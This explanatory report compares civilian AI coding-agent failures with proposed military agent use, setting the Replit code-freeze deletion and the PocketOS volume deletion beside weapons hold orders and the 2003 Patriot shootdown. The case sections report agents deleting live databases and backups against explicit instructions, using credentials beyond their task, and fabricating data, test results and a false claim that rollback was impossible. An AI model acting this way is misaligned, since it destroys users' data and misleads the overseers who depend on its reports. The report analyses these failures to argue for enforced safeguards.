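# What civilian AI agent failures predict for military use

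## Civilian agents, military staffs and what it takes to predict one from the other

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that pursues a task over many steps by operating other software. It can search a database, send an email or place an order, and engineers call each action a tool call. The use of agents has spread fast. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a survey in which 35 percent of organisations across 116 countries had begun to use them. Some agents have failed in public. For example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software.

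Armed forces now use the same technology. In December 2025 the US Defense Department, which has called itself the Department of War since that September, opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a group of agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders stay in charge of every decision.

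Little is public about how such military agents perform, so people cite the much fuller record of civilian agents. In Washington Technology's report on the launch, *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), the software founder Illia Pashkov pointed to a company whose agent had wiped its production database, the live one that the business ran on. Whether that example is a sound warning or a loose analogy depends on how agents work and what a military headquarters would use them for.

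### How an agent works

A language model by itself only extends the text it is given, one piece at a time, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. It cannot open a file or look at a calendar. Everything else in an agent is ordinary software that engineers build around the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide co-written with security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists the usual additions: tools, outside data sources, memory, a planning workflow, and the privileges that let the system act. The agent's instructions, whether standing rules from whoever runs it or the task of the moment, also reach the model as text to continue from.

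In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic describes the rest as a loop in which the model takes in the situation, plans a step, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats until it has met the goal.

An office manager might give an AI agent a harmless job by typing, "Find an hour next week when Ana, Ben and Chloe are free, and book a room." The surrounding program sends the model this sentence, the standing rules and a list of available tools. The model responds with a line of text requesting the three calendars. The program runs the request and adds the calendars to the end of the text so far. On the next pass, the model picks Tuesday at ten and requests a room, but the booking system returns an error because someone else has the room then. The model tries eleven, gets a confirmation, sends three invitations and writes the manager a short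 note saying the job is done.

Agents are useful because nobody has to approve each intermediate step, but this also means that an early error carries into every later step. If the calendar tool reports Ben's hours in another time zone and the model does not catch this, the room booking, the invitations and the note will all have the wrong time.

Long tasks make this worse. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100 and its mistakes are never corrected. It then completes a four-step task about 96 percent of the time and a fifty-step task about 60 percent of the time. Real agents do not follow this calculation exactly, because a model can recover after an error message or build on a mistake. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat this build-up as a distinct property of agents, since each step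 feeds the next and the same starting point therefore leads to a range of outcomes. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, concludes that military agents need checks partway through a task and a limit on how far they run unsupervised.

Permissions matter as much as the model does. Suppose the office has a rule that agents never move anyone's existing meeting. The office can add the rule to the agent's standing instructions as a written instruction, which the model will usually follow but sometimes not. Or it can use an enforced permission, giving the agent an account with no right to edit other people's meetings, so that an attempt to move one fails whatever text the model produces. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put great weight on permissions, reasoning that an agent's privileges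 set the level of risk it can introduce.

### Advice and action

Some civilian failures involve no agent. A customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy has produced a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. It has not changed any records, so harm follows only if somebody relies on the statement, whereas an agent with the same fault could pay out the refund.

Companies disagree about whether chatbots count as agents. CSIS found that IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots from their definitions of an agent, while McKinsey has described a customer-service chatbot as a rudimentary one. CSIS advises defence buyers to ask whether a system generates options, routes information or carries out decisions, and what it may start without a human's approval.

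A chatbot's error has to pass through a person before it does damage, but this protects a headquarters less than it might seem, because staff act on what other people write. If an officer pastes a fuel figure invented by a chatbot into a briefing, the figure appears to come from the officer, and the next reader has less reason to doubt it than the officer did. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes the officer more likely to paste it in.

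### What a military staff does

A military staff is the group of people who do a commander's information work. They gather reports, draft plans, pass on orders and check whether anyone carried them out. Staff officers are not commanders, as USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations* explains, but they may issue orders in the commander's name if authorised.

Military staffs have long divided their work by function. *FM 101-5 Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940), a US Army manual, sorts a commander's duties into personnel, military intelligence, operations and training, and supply and evacuation. In the scheme that ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* describes, the same functions still carry the numbers 1 to 4, and a letter before the number shows the level of the headquarters. S is for brigades and below, G for divisions and above, and J for headquarters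 that combine several services. A battalion's S4 therefore runs supply, and a joint force's J2 handles intelligence.

Much of this is office work, and agents could be used in any part of it. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe two administrative examples. Ask Sage is a platform that offers US government staff language models and agents for coding, acquisition and compliance. GAMECHANGER is a tool for searching the Pentagon's enormous body of policy, and they consider it fairly safe because it mostly finds documents and writes little. The Pentagon's digital and AI office announced GAMECHANGER's move to GenAI.mil in June 2026 (CDAO, 2026).

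Richard and colleagues sketch a logistics agent that queries supply feeds across a theatre and proposes, without being asked, which units to move where. They also sketch a planning agent that divides a campaign objective among subagents for supplies, strike options and intelligence collection. Davidovic imagines an intelligence agent that finds four vehicles in drone footage, reads a patrol's report of a small convoy, and treats the mismatch with an intercepted fuel request as a clue. All three examples are illustrative. Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have got, and that no public evidence shows language-model agents at the core of Lattice, the battle-management software from the defence company Anduril. Still, the ambition is on record in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary that describes Agent Network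 as reaching from campaign planning through execution.

Enthusiasts also want to shrink the staff itself. According to *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), a Defense One article on research at CSIS, headquarters have grown to handle more information and now struggle with coordination. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend smaller staffs that work with AI agents, with humans who verify the agents' recommendations and take over if networks fail. But a smaller staff has fewer people to do the verifying. The Pentagon's AI office paid for that study, and Strohmeyer works at Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor for such systems.

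### When a failure transfers

A civilian failure transfers to a military system if three things hold:

1. The mechanism that produced the failure is present in the military system.
2. The conditions that trigger it occur there.
3. Military safeguards do not stop it.

Civilian failures carry over to military use to varying degrees, so it helps to treat the conditions for transfer as factors to be multiplied. The share of tasks that end in a harmful error is the share that contain the trigger, times the share of those in which the fault appears, times the share of those faults that the safeguards miss. To take invented numbers, if 5 percent of tasks contain the trigger, the fault appears in 10 percent of those, and the safeguards miss 10 percent of the faults, one task in 2,000 ends in a harmful error. If any factor is close to zero, even an alarming civilian failure is a poor guide to military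 use.

People misjudge safeguards more easily than any other factor. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same faulty summary, they may still miss one in ten together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Whether a civilian failure predicts a military one depends partly on which part of the system causes it. Richard and colleagues separate the model, the agent (the model plus its tools, memory and control loop) and the deployed system, which includes the operators and their organisation. A fault in the model, such as hallucination, carries over to any system that uses the model. A fault in the surrounding software carries over only if the military's contractors build theirs the same way. A fault in the organisation, such as a manager who never reads the logs, may be absent from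 a headquarters that has different faults.

An example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrates the test. A company runs an agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the same agent ran on an army network, the mechanism would carry over, because the model would still act on the whole request and nothing would check whether the person asking had the authority. The trigger would be at least as likely, since an intruder on a military network has good reason to want the logs deleted. Whether the failure transfers then depends on the safeguard. It does not transfer if the agent's account cannot delete logs, but it probably does if only a written instruction forbids deleting them.

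### Stakes, adversaries, oversight and tempo

Four differences between a company and a military headquarters most affect what civilian agent failures predict for military use. Each can make the military case better or worse, though people usually cite them as reasons it must be worse. Suppose an agent orders 40 air filters instead of 400, once for a firm's delivery vans and once for an armoured battalion.

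A firm loses money if its vans stand idle, but people may die if a battalion's vehicles stand idle on the morning of an attack. Yet a battalion in barracks with a full storeroom may hardly notice, while a firm that keeps no spares will be in trouble within days. The stakes affect how much harm an error does but not how often it happens, unless they lead someone to add a safeguard. Wood and colleagues similarly observe that military software that analyses intelligence and military software that nominates targets can make the same mistake with the same inaccuracy, and that the difference lies in what people do with the output.

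Adversaries affect how likely a failure is to be triggered. An enemy intelligence service has the money, patience and motive to plant a false stock report, which is why The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) calls for stress tests of agent-supported staffs under cyber and electronic attack. But a battalion's agent on a closed network receives messages from far fewer strangers than the firm's agent, which may read email from anyone.

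The military may have an advantage in oversight, because the battalion's order needs a supply officer's signature and the firm may have nobody in that role. But after two hundred correct orders in a row, the officer may sign without checking carefully. Review is even weaker when the agent's work is too large for a person to follow. Davidovic argues that no human could oversee battlefield data fusion by agents in real time, and that any oversight would have to run through another AI tool. One defence intelligence security official, who was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, conceded to Washington Technology that keeping track of how they all perform is a major challenge.

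Military tempo also leaves less time to catch errors. In peacetime the filter order may sit in a queue for a week, where anyone who spots the missing zero can correct it, but on campaign the lorry leaves within the hour. The Pentagon wants to shorten these intervals further. Stanley (2026), its AI chief, told Congress that its data and targeting systems had shortened targeting timelines during Operation Epic Fury, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets within weeks. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, worry that commercial pressure for speed will crowd out verification, and that opposing automated systems could drive each other into cycles that no human can follow. But speed can also help in the storeroom, where an agent that recounts the stock every hour might correct its own order before anyone loads the lorry.

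### Whether office mishaps say anything about war

The sceptical view is that civilian failures predict very little about military use. The best support for it comes from Wood and colleagues, who reviewed military uses of AI from facial recognition to aerial refuelling and concluded that a criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. Facial recognition raises worries about ethnic bias, for example, while software that transcribes intercepted speech is more likely to mistranscribe a local dialect. If criticisms do not reliably transfer between military systems, an AI agent's failure in a shop should be even weaker evidence of how one would perform in a headquarters. Richard and colleagues, who take the risks seriously, caution that classified programmes may already have closed gaps that look open from outside, and that the findings they borrow from other fields have not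 yet been tested under command conditions.

The opposite view is that militaries inherit the faults of civilian models because they buy the same models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists the purchases: Defense Llama, which Scale AI made in 2024 by further training Meta's Llama 3 for military work; Thunderforge, a 2025 planning platform with agents from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft; and contracts of July 2025 with Anthropic, Google and xAI for agentic systems. Richard and colleagues write that the software around a model can limit the effect of its faults but not remove them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-security agency, announced that guidance on 1 May,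 and Agent Network followed in June.

A military agent built on the same model as a civilian one probably inherits the model's faults. This proves less than advocates of the inheritance argument tend to claim, because it does not show whether the trigger for a failure will occur or whether a safeguard will hold. Sceptics, however, must account for how much staff work is office work. A military supply clerk ordering filters does nearly the same job as a clerk in a delivery firm, and Wood and colleagues themselves expect hallucination, faulty analysis and unpredictable output when language models are used for military email and reports. The comparison is strongest for this kind of work and weakens as an agent's output moves closer to a decision to open fire, which has no counterpart in any company.

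## The Replit code freeze and weapons hold orders

Of the well-known civilian failures, the Replit deletion most resembles a breach of fire discipline, because the agent acted while under an order not to. Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a person describes the software they want in ordinary language and an agent writes it, tests it and puts it online. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, tried the service in July 2025 and posted about it on X as he went. Nearly everything public about the case comes from his posts and screenshots and Replit's replies.

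### What happened

*Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) dates the start of the trial to 10 July. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin does not write code himself, but he had a prototype within hours, and by 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The agent had already caused problems by then. On 13 July it added invented people to his database and overwrote the database without asking, and on 16 July he found that it had produced test results from made-up data.

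Lemkin responded with rules in replit.md, a file of directives for the agent. They forbade any change without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. He also declared a "code and action freeze". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The Register gives the same number, but next to his complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, so some of the warnings may have been about invented data rather than the freeze.

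According to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), a batch job failed on 18 July, the ninth day, and Lemkin pressed the agent to explain why. The agent replied that the database had appeared empty, that it had run a database command without permission, and that live records for 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were gone.

Lemkin then asked about rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent answered that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and the rollback worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* dates his post about the recovery to 18 July and The Register dates it to 19 July, so the data was back within about a day. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* still lists permanent data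 loss.

The damage was modest. According to heise, the records were real but the app was a demonstration, and Lemkin put his own loss at about 100 hours of work. The Stack wrote that the word "production" overstated what was a quickly built test project. On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose a freeze again. He posted that nobody could enforce one, and within seconds the agent broke it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that day that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which he said "should never be possible". He said Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically, and he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported. He also promised a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking the code.

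Replit does not seem to have published a full postmortem, so some details of the incident are better supported than others. The company has confirmed the deletion and the lack of separation between databases. Lemkin's testimony and screenshots support the freeze, the warnings and the recovery. The name of the command, the empty database and the motive come only from the agent's own messages. The record counts also came from the agent, and SaaStr later repeated them.

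### What the agent's confession is worth

Those messages made headlines. The agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and made a catastrophic error in judgment, and when Lemkin asked, it rated the severity 95 out of 100. Readers could easily mistake this for an admission from the only witness.

Part of the agent's confession answered a leading question. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreeing. The question already included the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent was likely to agree whatever had caused the deletion. But the question cannot explain the whole confession, because by heise's account the agent had already written that it ran the command without permission because it panicked. It confirmed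 the full deletion only when Lemkin asked further.

A model also has no record of the computation behind its earlier steps, only the transcript. It can accurately repeat a command from the transcript, as any reader could. But when someone asks why it ran the command, it composes a new explanation that fits the conversation, and the human writing it was trained on includes many people who explain their mistakes by saying they panicked.

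The developer Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, goes further and argues that pressing a model to admit fault changes its later output. Each admission becomes part of the text the model continues from, which makes it more likely to write as an incompetent assistant would. He recommends correcting the error flatly and moving on, or starting a fresh conversation. He bases this argument on how models generate text and offers no experiment, but it fits the Replit case. Lemkin had been accusing the agent of lying for days, and he asked it for an apology letter, which he then found to be full of half-truths. Another agent, which deleted the database of the software firm PocketOS in April 2026, produced a confession in a similar tone, which Live Science quoted in the title of its article, *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

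People give weight to a human confession partly because the speaker loses something by confessing, which isn't true of a model. This agent also made a confident but false statement about rollback in the same conversation.

The cause of the data loss is also unclear, because the agent said the database appeared empty before it ran the command. Either a faulty query made a full database look empty, or something had already emptied it, perhaps an earlier action by the same agent. The command it named, `npm run db:push`, usually changes a database's structure to match the code, which can destroy data but does not always. Investigators could establish the order of events from server logs, but not from the agent's confession alone.

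The confession still has some use as a lead, because it names a command that an investigator could look for and cites a rule that anyone can find in replit.md. A military inquiry could use an agent's account of its error in the same way, provided somebody had kept the tool calls, the text the model received at each step, and the permissions in force at the time. Without those records, the inquiry could not test the account, however articulate it was.

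### Why the freeze did not hold

Panic is not needed to explain why the agent broke the freeze. The freeze was a few lines in the long text that the model received on each pass through its loop. Other parts of that text made a change to the database more likely, including a tool result that suggested the database was broken, since a coding model's training makes it likely to attempt a repair. The model then requested a command, and the surrounding software ran it because the agent's account had permission to change the live database and no program checked the command against the freeze.

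Repeating a rule or writing it in capital letters can make an agent less likely to break it, but the agent is still able to. Over a hundred hours of work, even a small chance of a violation at each step adds up. It is also unclear whether the rule was still in the model's context when the agent deleted the records. Even if an agent quotes a rule afterwards, it may have just reread the file.

The Stack put much of the blame on Lemkin, who never posted his full prompts and who believed what the agent told him about rollback, although Replit's own documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Experienced developers routinely keep experiments away from live data. That criticism is fair, and it matters for the military comparison because a defence contractor should know better than a first-time user. But Lemkin could not have kept the two apart by being careful, because Replit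 used one database for preview, testing and production. According to SaaStr's account, the team never imagined that the preview and development databases were the same.

Replit responded by enforcing limits on the agent's database access. Its current documentation, *Development and production*, states that the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps, the agent can view live data only through a read-only copy. If the model produced the July command today, the command would reach the development database, regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions.

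The agent can still delete a column or a table in the development database, and publishing the app makes the same change in the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves, but the user may not read the warning. The documentation also mentions apps that connect to an outside database with credentials the user has added, and the promise about the production database presumably does not cover those outside databases.

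A code freeze is harder to enforce than a separation of databases, because the agent needs to be able to change code on most days. Someone has to be able to block those changes in a way the agent cannot override. Replit's planning mode is a step towards this, since it lets the agent discuss the project without changing the code, but SaaStr doubted that it would amount to a true freeze.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

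Air-defence crews often detect an aircraft before they know whose it is. US and allied forces therefore control their fire with three standing orders, each of which sets a weapons control status:

- Under *weapons free*, a unit may fire at any target that it has not positively identified as friendly.
- Under *weapons tight*, it may fire only at targets that it has identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons hold*, it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

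U.S. Air Force doctrine gives authority over weapons control status to the area air defence commander, or to a qualified regional or sector commander, who may delegate it down to the tactical level. The status is one of three tools for managing the air battle, along with air defence warnings, which indicate how likely an attack is, and fire control orders, which deal with particular engagements.

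The headquarters that controls a battery sends it all three statuses by voice or data link, and the crew has to apply them. Under weapons free, the crew must rule out that the target is friendly before firing. Under weapons tight, it must identify the target as hostile, and under weapons hold, it may fire only if it is attacked or specifically ordered to. Enforcement depends largely on people, through training, supervisors who watch the same screens, and the prospect of a court martial. The crew also sets its equipment to suit the order, for example by leaving launchers on standby.

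So weapons hold, despite the hardware involved, is an instruction like Lemkin's freeze, and giving the order does not itself disable a missile. It works because the people who receive it are trained to obey it and because someone has set the equipment to match.

### Where the two orders differ

Only Lemkin was supposed to lift the freeze, but nothing in the system tied permission to him. A model receives permission as text, so a sentence in a file or a tool result that reads like approval may have the same effect as real approval. A battery has a named superior and procedures for checking that a message is genuine. The military arrangement is clearly better, as long as people operate it. An agent that received control orders as text in its prompt would have the same problem as Replit's agent unless separate software verified the sender.

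The self-defence exception in a weapons hold order is a harder problem. The code freeze had no exceptions, yet the agent explained its action as if there were one, saying that the database looked damaged and so it took emergency action. Any rule with an emergency clause depends on someone recognising an emergency correctly. A false radar track can lead a battery to fire in self-defence, just as an empty query result seems to have led the coding agent to act.

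The self-defence exception also limits what enforced permissions can do. Replit could remove its agent's permission to change live data, but a battery that may defend itself must remain able to fire throughout a weapons hold, so it has no equivalent of read-only access. Either the crew must judge at the time whether firing is permitted, or engineers must build that judgement into the system beforehand.

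Both orders are ambiguous. A code freeze might cover only program files, or also a command that reshapes a database. Lemkin's phrase "code and action freeze" was broad, but the model still had to apply it to each command. A crew unsure whether a drone counts as a threat under weapons hold can ask headquarters if there is time. An agent can also stop and ask, but only if the model produces a question instead of a command. Lemkin tried to get it to do this by requiring it to show him changes first.

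Orders can also arrive too late. An agent takes in new instructions between steps, so a freeze typed while a command is running does not stop that command. The comparable air defence order is "hold fire", which requires a unit to stop engaging a target and, where the system allows it, to destroy missiles already in flight. A late order is worse in the military case because nobody can undo a missile hit, whereas Lemkin had his records back in about a day.

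### The 2003 Patriot shootdown

On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In March another Patriot battery had destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members.

The details of the April shootdown are less certain than the loss itself. According to the usual account, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado loss as a precaution, so that they could not fire. On 2 April the system displayed an incoming ballistic missile where there was none. An officer at the controlling headquarters told the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", meaning that it should prepare. But the battery's system was set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, and it fired once the launchers were ready.

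If that account is right, nobody disobeyed an order. The officer's instruction was reasonable for a battery in manual mode, and the automatic setting was harmless while the launchers were on standby. Together they were lethal, and the people involved did not notice the combination. Lemkin's situation was similar in one respect. His instructions were sensible for a system with separate databases, but the system had only one. In both cases, checking the orders alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

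The Patriot shootdown is a limited precedent because the system's software followed its fixed rules and settings, whereas the Replit agent departed from its instructions. The shootdown is evidence that hidden settings can defeat a careful order, but it doesn't show how often a language model would ignore one. A military agent could have both problems at once.

### Physical interlocks

Defenders of the military's position can reply that weapons have physical interlocks, while Lemkin's database had no equivalent. A launcher on standby does not fire, and many weapons need a key, an arming switch or a second person's action. Where such interlocks exist, this is a good reply, because they don't depend on how anyone reads an instruction. An agent with no connection to a launcher cannot fire it, whatever text the model produces.

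The Patriot case weakens the reply a little. Standby was an interlock, and it worked until someone released it for a different purpose. An interlock guards against a wrong command only while engaged, and during a campaign, crews often release interlocks because they have to be ready.

The larger problem is that most of the work now proposed for military agents doesn't directly involve firing weapons. An arming switch doesn't stop an agent from deleting a maintenance record, sending a draft order to the wrong units, removing a hospital from a list of protected sites, or changing the label on an aircraft in a shared air picture. Under a weapons tight order, a crew may fire at a target identified as hostile, so if an agent labels a friendly aircraft as hostile and nobody catches the error, the crew can shoot it down without violating the order.

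Permissions can be enforced for tasks like these, but somebody has to design them for each task. An agent could be allowed to propose a change of identity but not to make it, or to draft an order without having an account that can send it. Judged by the conditions for transfer, the mechanism of the Replit failure would be present in any military agent that receives its restrictions as text, and the trigger, a long task with a standing prohibition and an unexpected result in the middle, is common in staff work. Whether the failure transfers therefore depends on the safeguard. The Replit case predicts little if the agent's account cannot perform the forbidden action, but if only a sentence in the prompt forbids it, a headquarters should expect the agent to break the rule eventually.

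## The PocketOS deletion and how long errors take to undo

Lemkin had his records back within about a day, and his app was only a demonstration. Nine months later, on Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose customers needed their data the next morning. PocketOS, the firm whose agent wrote the confession that Live Science quoted, makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion took nine seconds, and getting the data back took about two days. That difference matters for military use because it limits which safeguards can help.

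### Nine seconds on a Friday

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. Instead of stopping to ask, it set about deleting a storage volume, the rented disk space that holds a database, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

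To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway one request with the token, and Railway's system ran it without requiring confirmation, deleting the live data and the volume's backups.

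Nobody has said exactly what the task was. Crane calls it routine, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says only that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. Both agree that nobody asked for a deletion. The agent may have meant to delete a test volume and deleted the live one by mistake, but that explanation comes from its own message afterwards, which deserves no more trust than the Replit agent's confession.

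Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. A writer for The Daily WTF, a blog about software failures, tested the tokens and reports in *Empty Pockets* that even the narrowest could do anything within one environment, so a token for changing live domains could also have deleted live data. This supports Crane's complaint, but the writer also faults PocketOS for leaving such a powerful token where an agent could read it, and for no longer keeping recent backups outside Railway.

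### How long the recovery took

Within ten minutes of the deletion, Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. More than thirty hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Restoring the old backup left newer clients without accounts in the database, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

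Some accounts describe only this stage. The Indian Express's *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported a partial backup with significant gaps, and Techzine wrote that data from recent months could not be fully recovered. Crane and Railway have since contradicted this. Leib's ABC News article *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

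Railway still had a copy of the data because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, but the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable on screen. Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. It is unclear when he starts counting, because Crane's first post already quotes a reply from him. Either way, most of the two days was spent reaching someone who could fix the problem, rather than on the half-hour repair. A military unit could lose time the same way if the only people who know about a spare copy work for a contractor, or lack clearance for the network that holds the data.

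Railway already let anyone who deleted a volume through its website undo the deletion within 48 hours. The agent used an older programming interface, meant for scripts, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface. An undo function protects data only from deletions made through the interfaces it covers, and an agent may well use an interface that people rarely use.

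### Newer models and ordinary backups

A newer model made a similar error three months later, according to a Reddit post that a Russian security site reported in Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison but uses a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool empties and rebuilds. The agent had given it the live database as the shadow database.

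The tool emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the database from outdated files. Two tables disappeared because those files did not include them. The agent reported the damage within minutes. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild and refill the site. A rule against deleting things might not have stopped this command, since the command is not named or intended for deletion. To remove the hazard, Prisma, which makes the tool, announced a version with no shadow database and no reset command (Madden, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, 2026).

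One Reddit post about a hobby site is weak evidence, but there are other reports about newer models. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) mentions two users who posted in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted a production database and nearly all the files on a Mac. These reports show that the problem has persisted in a newer generation of models, but not whether it has become rarer, because people rarely post about tasks that went well.

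The television case in Gil's headline probably doesn't belong on the list. On 15 October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, whose unnamed sources blamed an AI agent for wiping the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reports that TV4 found no AI was involved. TV4 has not published its investigation, but an inquiry and a named programme director are stronger evidence than anonymous sources.

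The case is still useful evidence about backups. The production company's backup had failed, so editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage, and the premiere moved from November to 2027. Whoever or whatever deleted the edit, the failed backup turned a one-day problem into a delay of weeks or months.

Other backups have been lost because an agent could delete them along with the original data. In an earlier case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 2.5 years of a developer's records and the snapshots he relied on as backups. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots* reports that Amazon's support staff helped restore them within about a day, and that the developer now plans to test regularly that his backups can be restored. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a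 since-deleted Reddit post in which Claude Code, asked to rebuild a copy of a project, wrote its own clean-up script and destroyed 48,218 files in 103 seconds, including the version history that would normally allow a recovery.

### Acting, noticing and recovering

Each of these cases involves three lengths of time: how long the action takes, how long it takes someone to notice it, and the recovery time, which ends when the earlier state is restored or an acceptable substitute is in place.

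| Case | Action | Noticing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 9 seconds | under 10 minutes | about two days |
| Opus 5 website | about 10 minutes | a few minutes | partial, with a rebuild |
| Claude Code project files | 103 seconds | not reported | none |

A supervisor can interrupt an action only if they notice it before it ends. At PocketOS, someone watching the screen would have had nine seconds to read the request, realise that the volume was live and stop the deletion. Nobody can do that reliably. When an action ends before anyone notices it, only a check beforehand or an undo afterwards can help, so a person who merely monitors the agent adds very little protection.

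Crane argues that a destructive request should need confirmation before it runs, through a step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF is sceptical because most cloud providers offer nothing like this to software that presents valid credentials. It prefers keys with narrow rights. The two proposals are compatible, since narrow keys block actions that the agent never needs and confirmation covers those it needs only occasionally.

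An agent can still request a deletion instantly, but Railway waits 48 hours before carrying it out, which gives people time to notice. A delay like this is often the easiest safeguard to add when the work can wait.

The harm also depends on how soon someone needs the data. PocketOS lost its database on Friday afternoon, and the rental counters opened on Saturday morning. If Railway had restored the data on Friday evening, few renters would have noticed. A two-day recovery would be fine for an archive but too slow to be useful for an air-defence picture.

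### Which military errors somebody can undo

Military agent tasks fall roughly into three groups: those where staff can use a record to undo an error, those where they can repair it at some cost and delay, and those where nobody can undo it. The figures in the examples below are invented.

Some errors can be undone from a record. For example, an agent tidying a brigade's maintenance database might delete the service history of 60 lorries at 14:00. A clerk notices at 15:00, technicians restore the previous night's copy by 17:00, and mechanics re-enter the day's work from paper job cards. The brigade has lost an afternoon if the lorries leave the next morning, but if a convoy leaves at 16:00, the transport officer has to guess which vehicles are safe to drive.

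An error that goes unnoticed at first would be worse. Suppose the agent changes the dates of brake inspections instead of deleting anything. Everything keeps working, so nobody looks for a problem. If the brigade keeps its backups for 14 days and a mechanic spots the error on day 20, every remaining copy contains the wrong dates. PocketOS noticed its deletion within minutes because its whole service stopped, so the case provides little evidence about how long a plausible wrong entry would go undetected.

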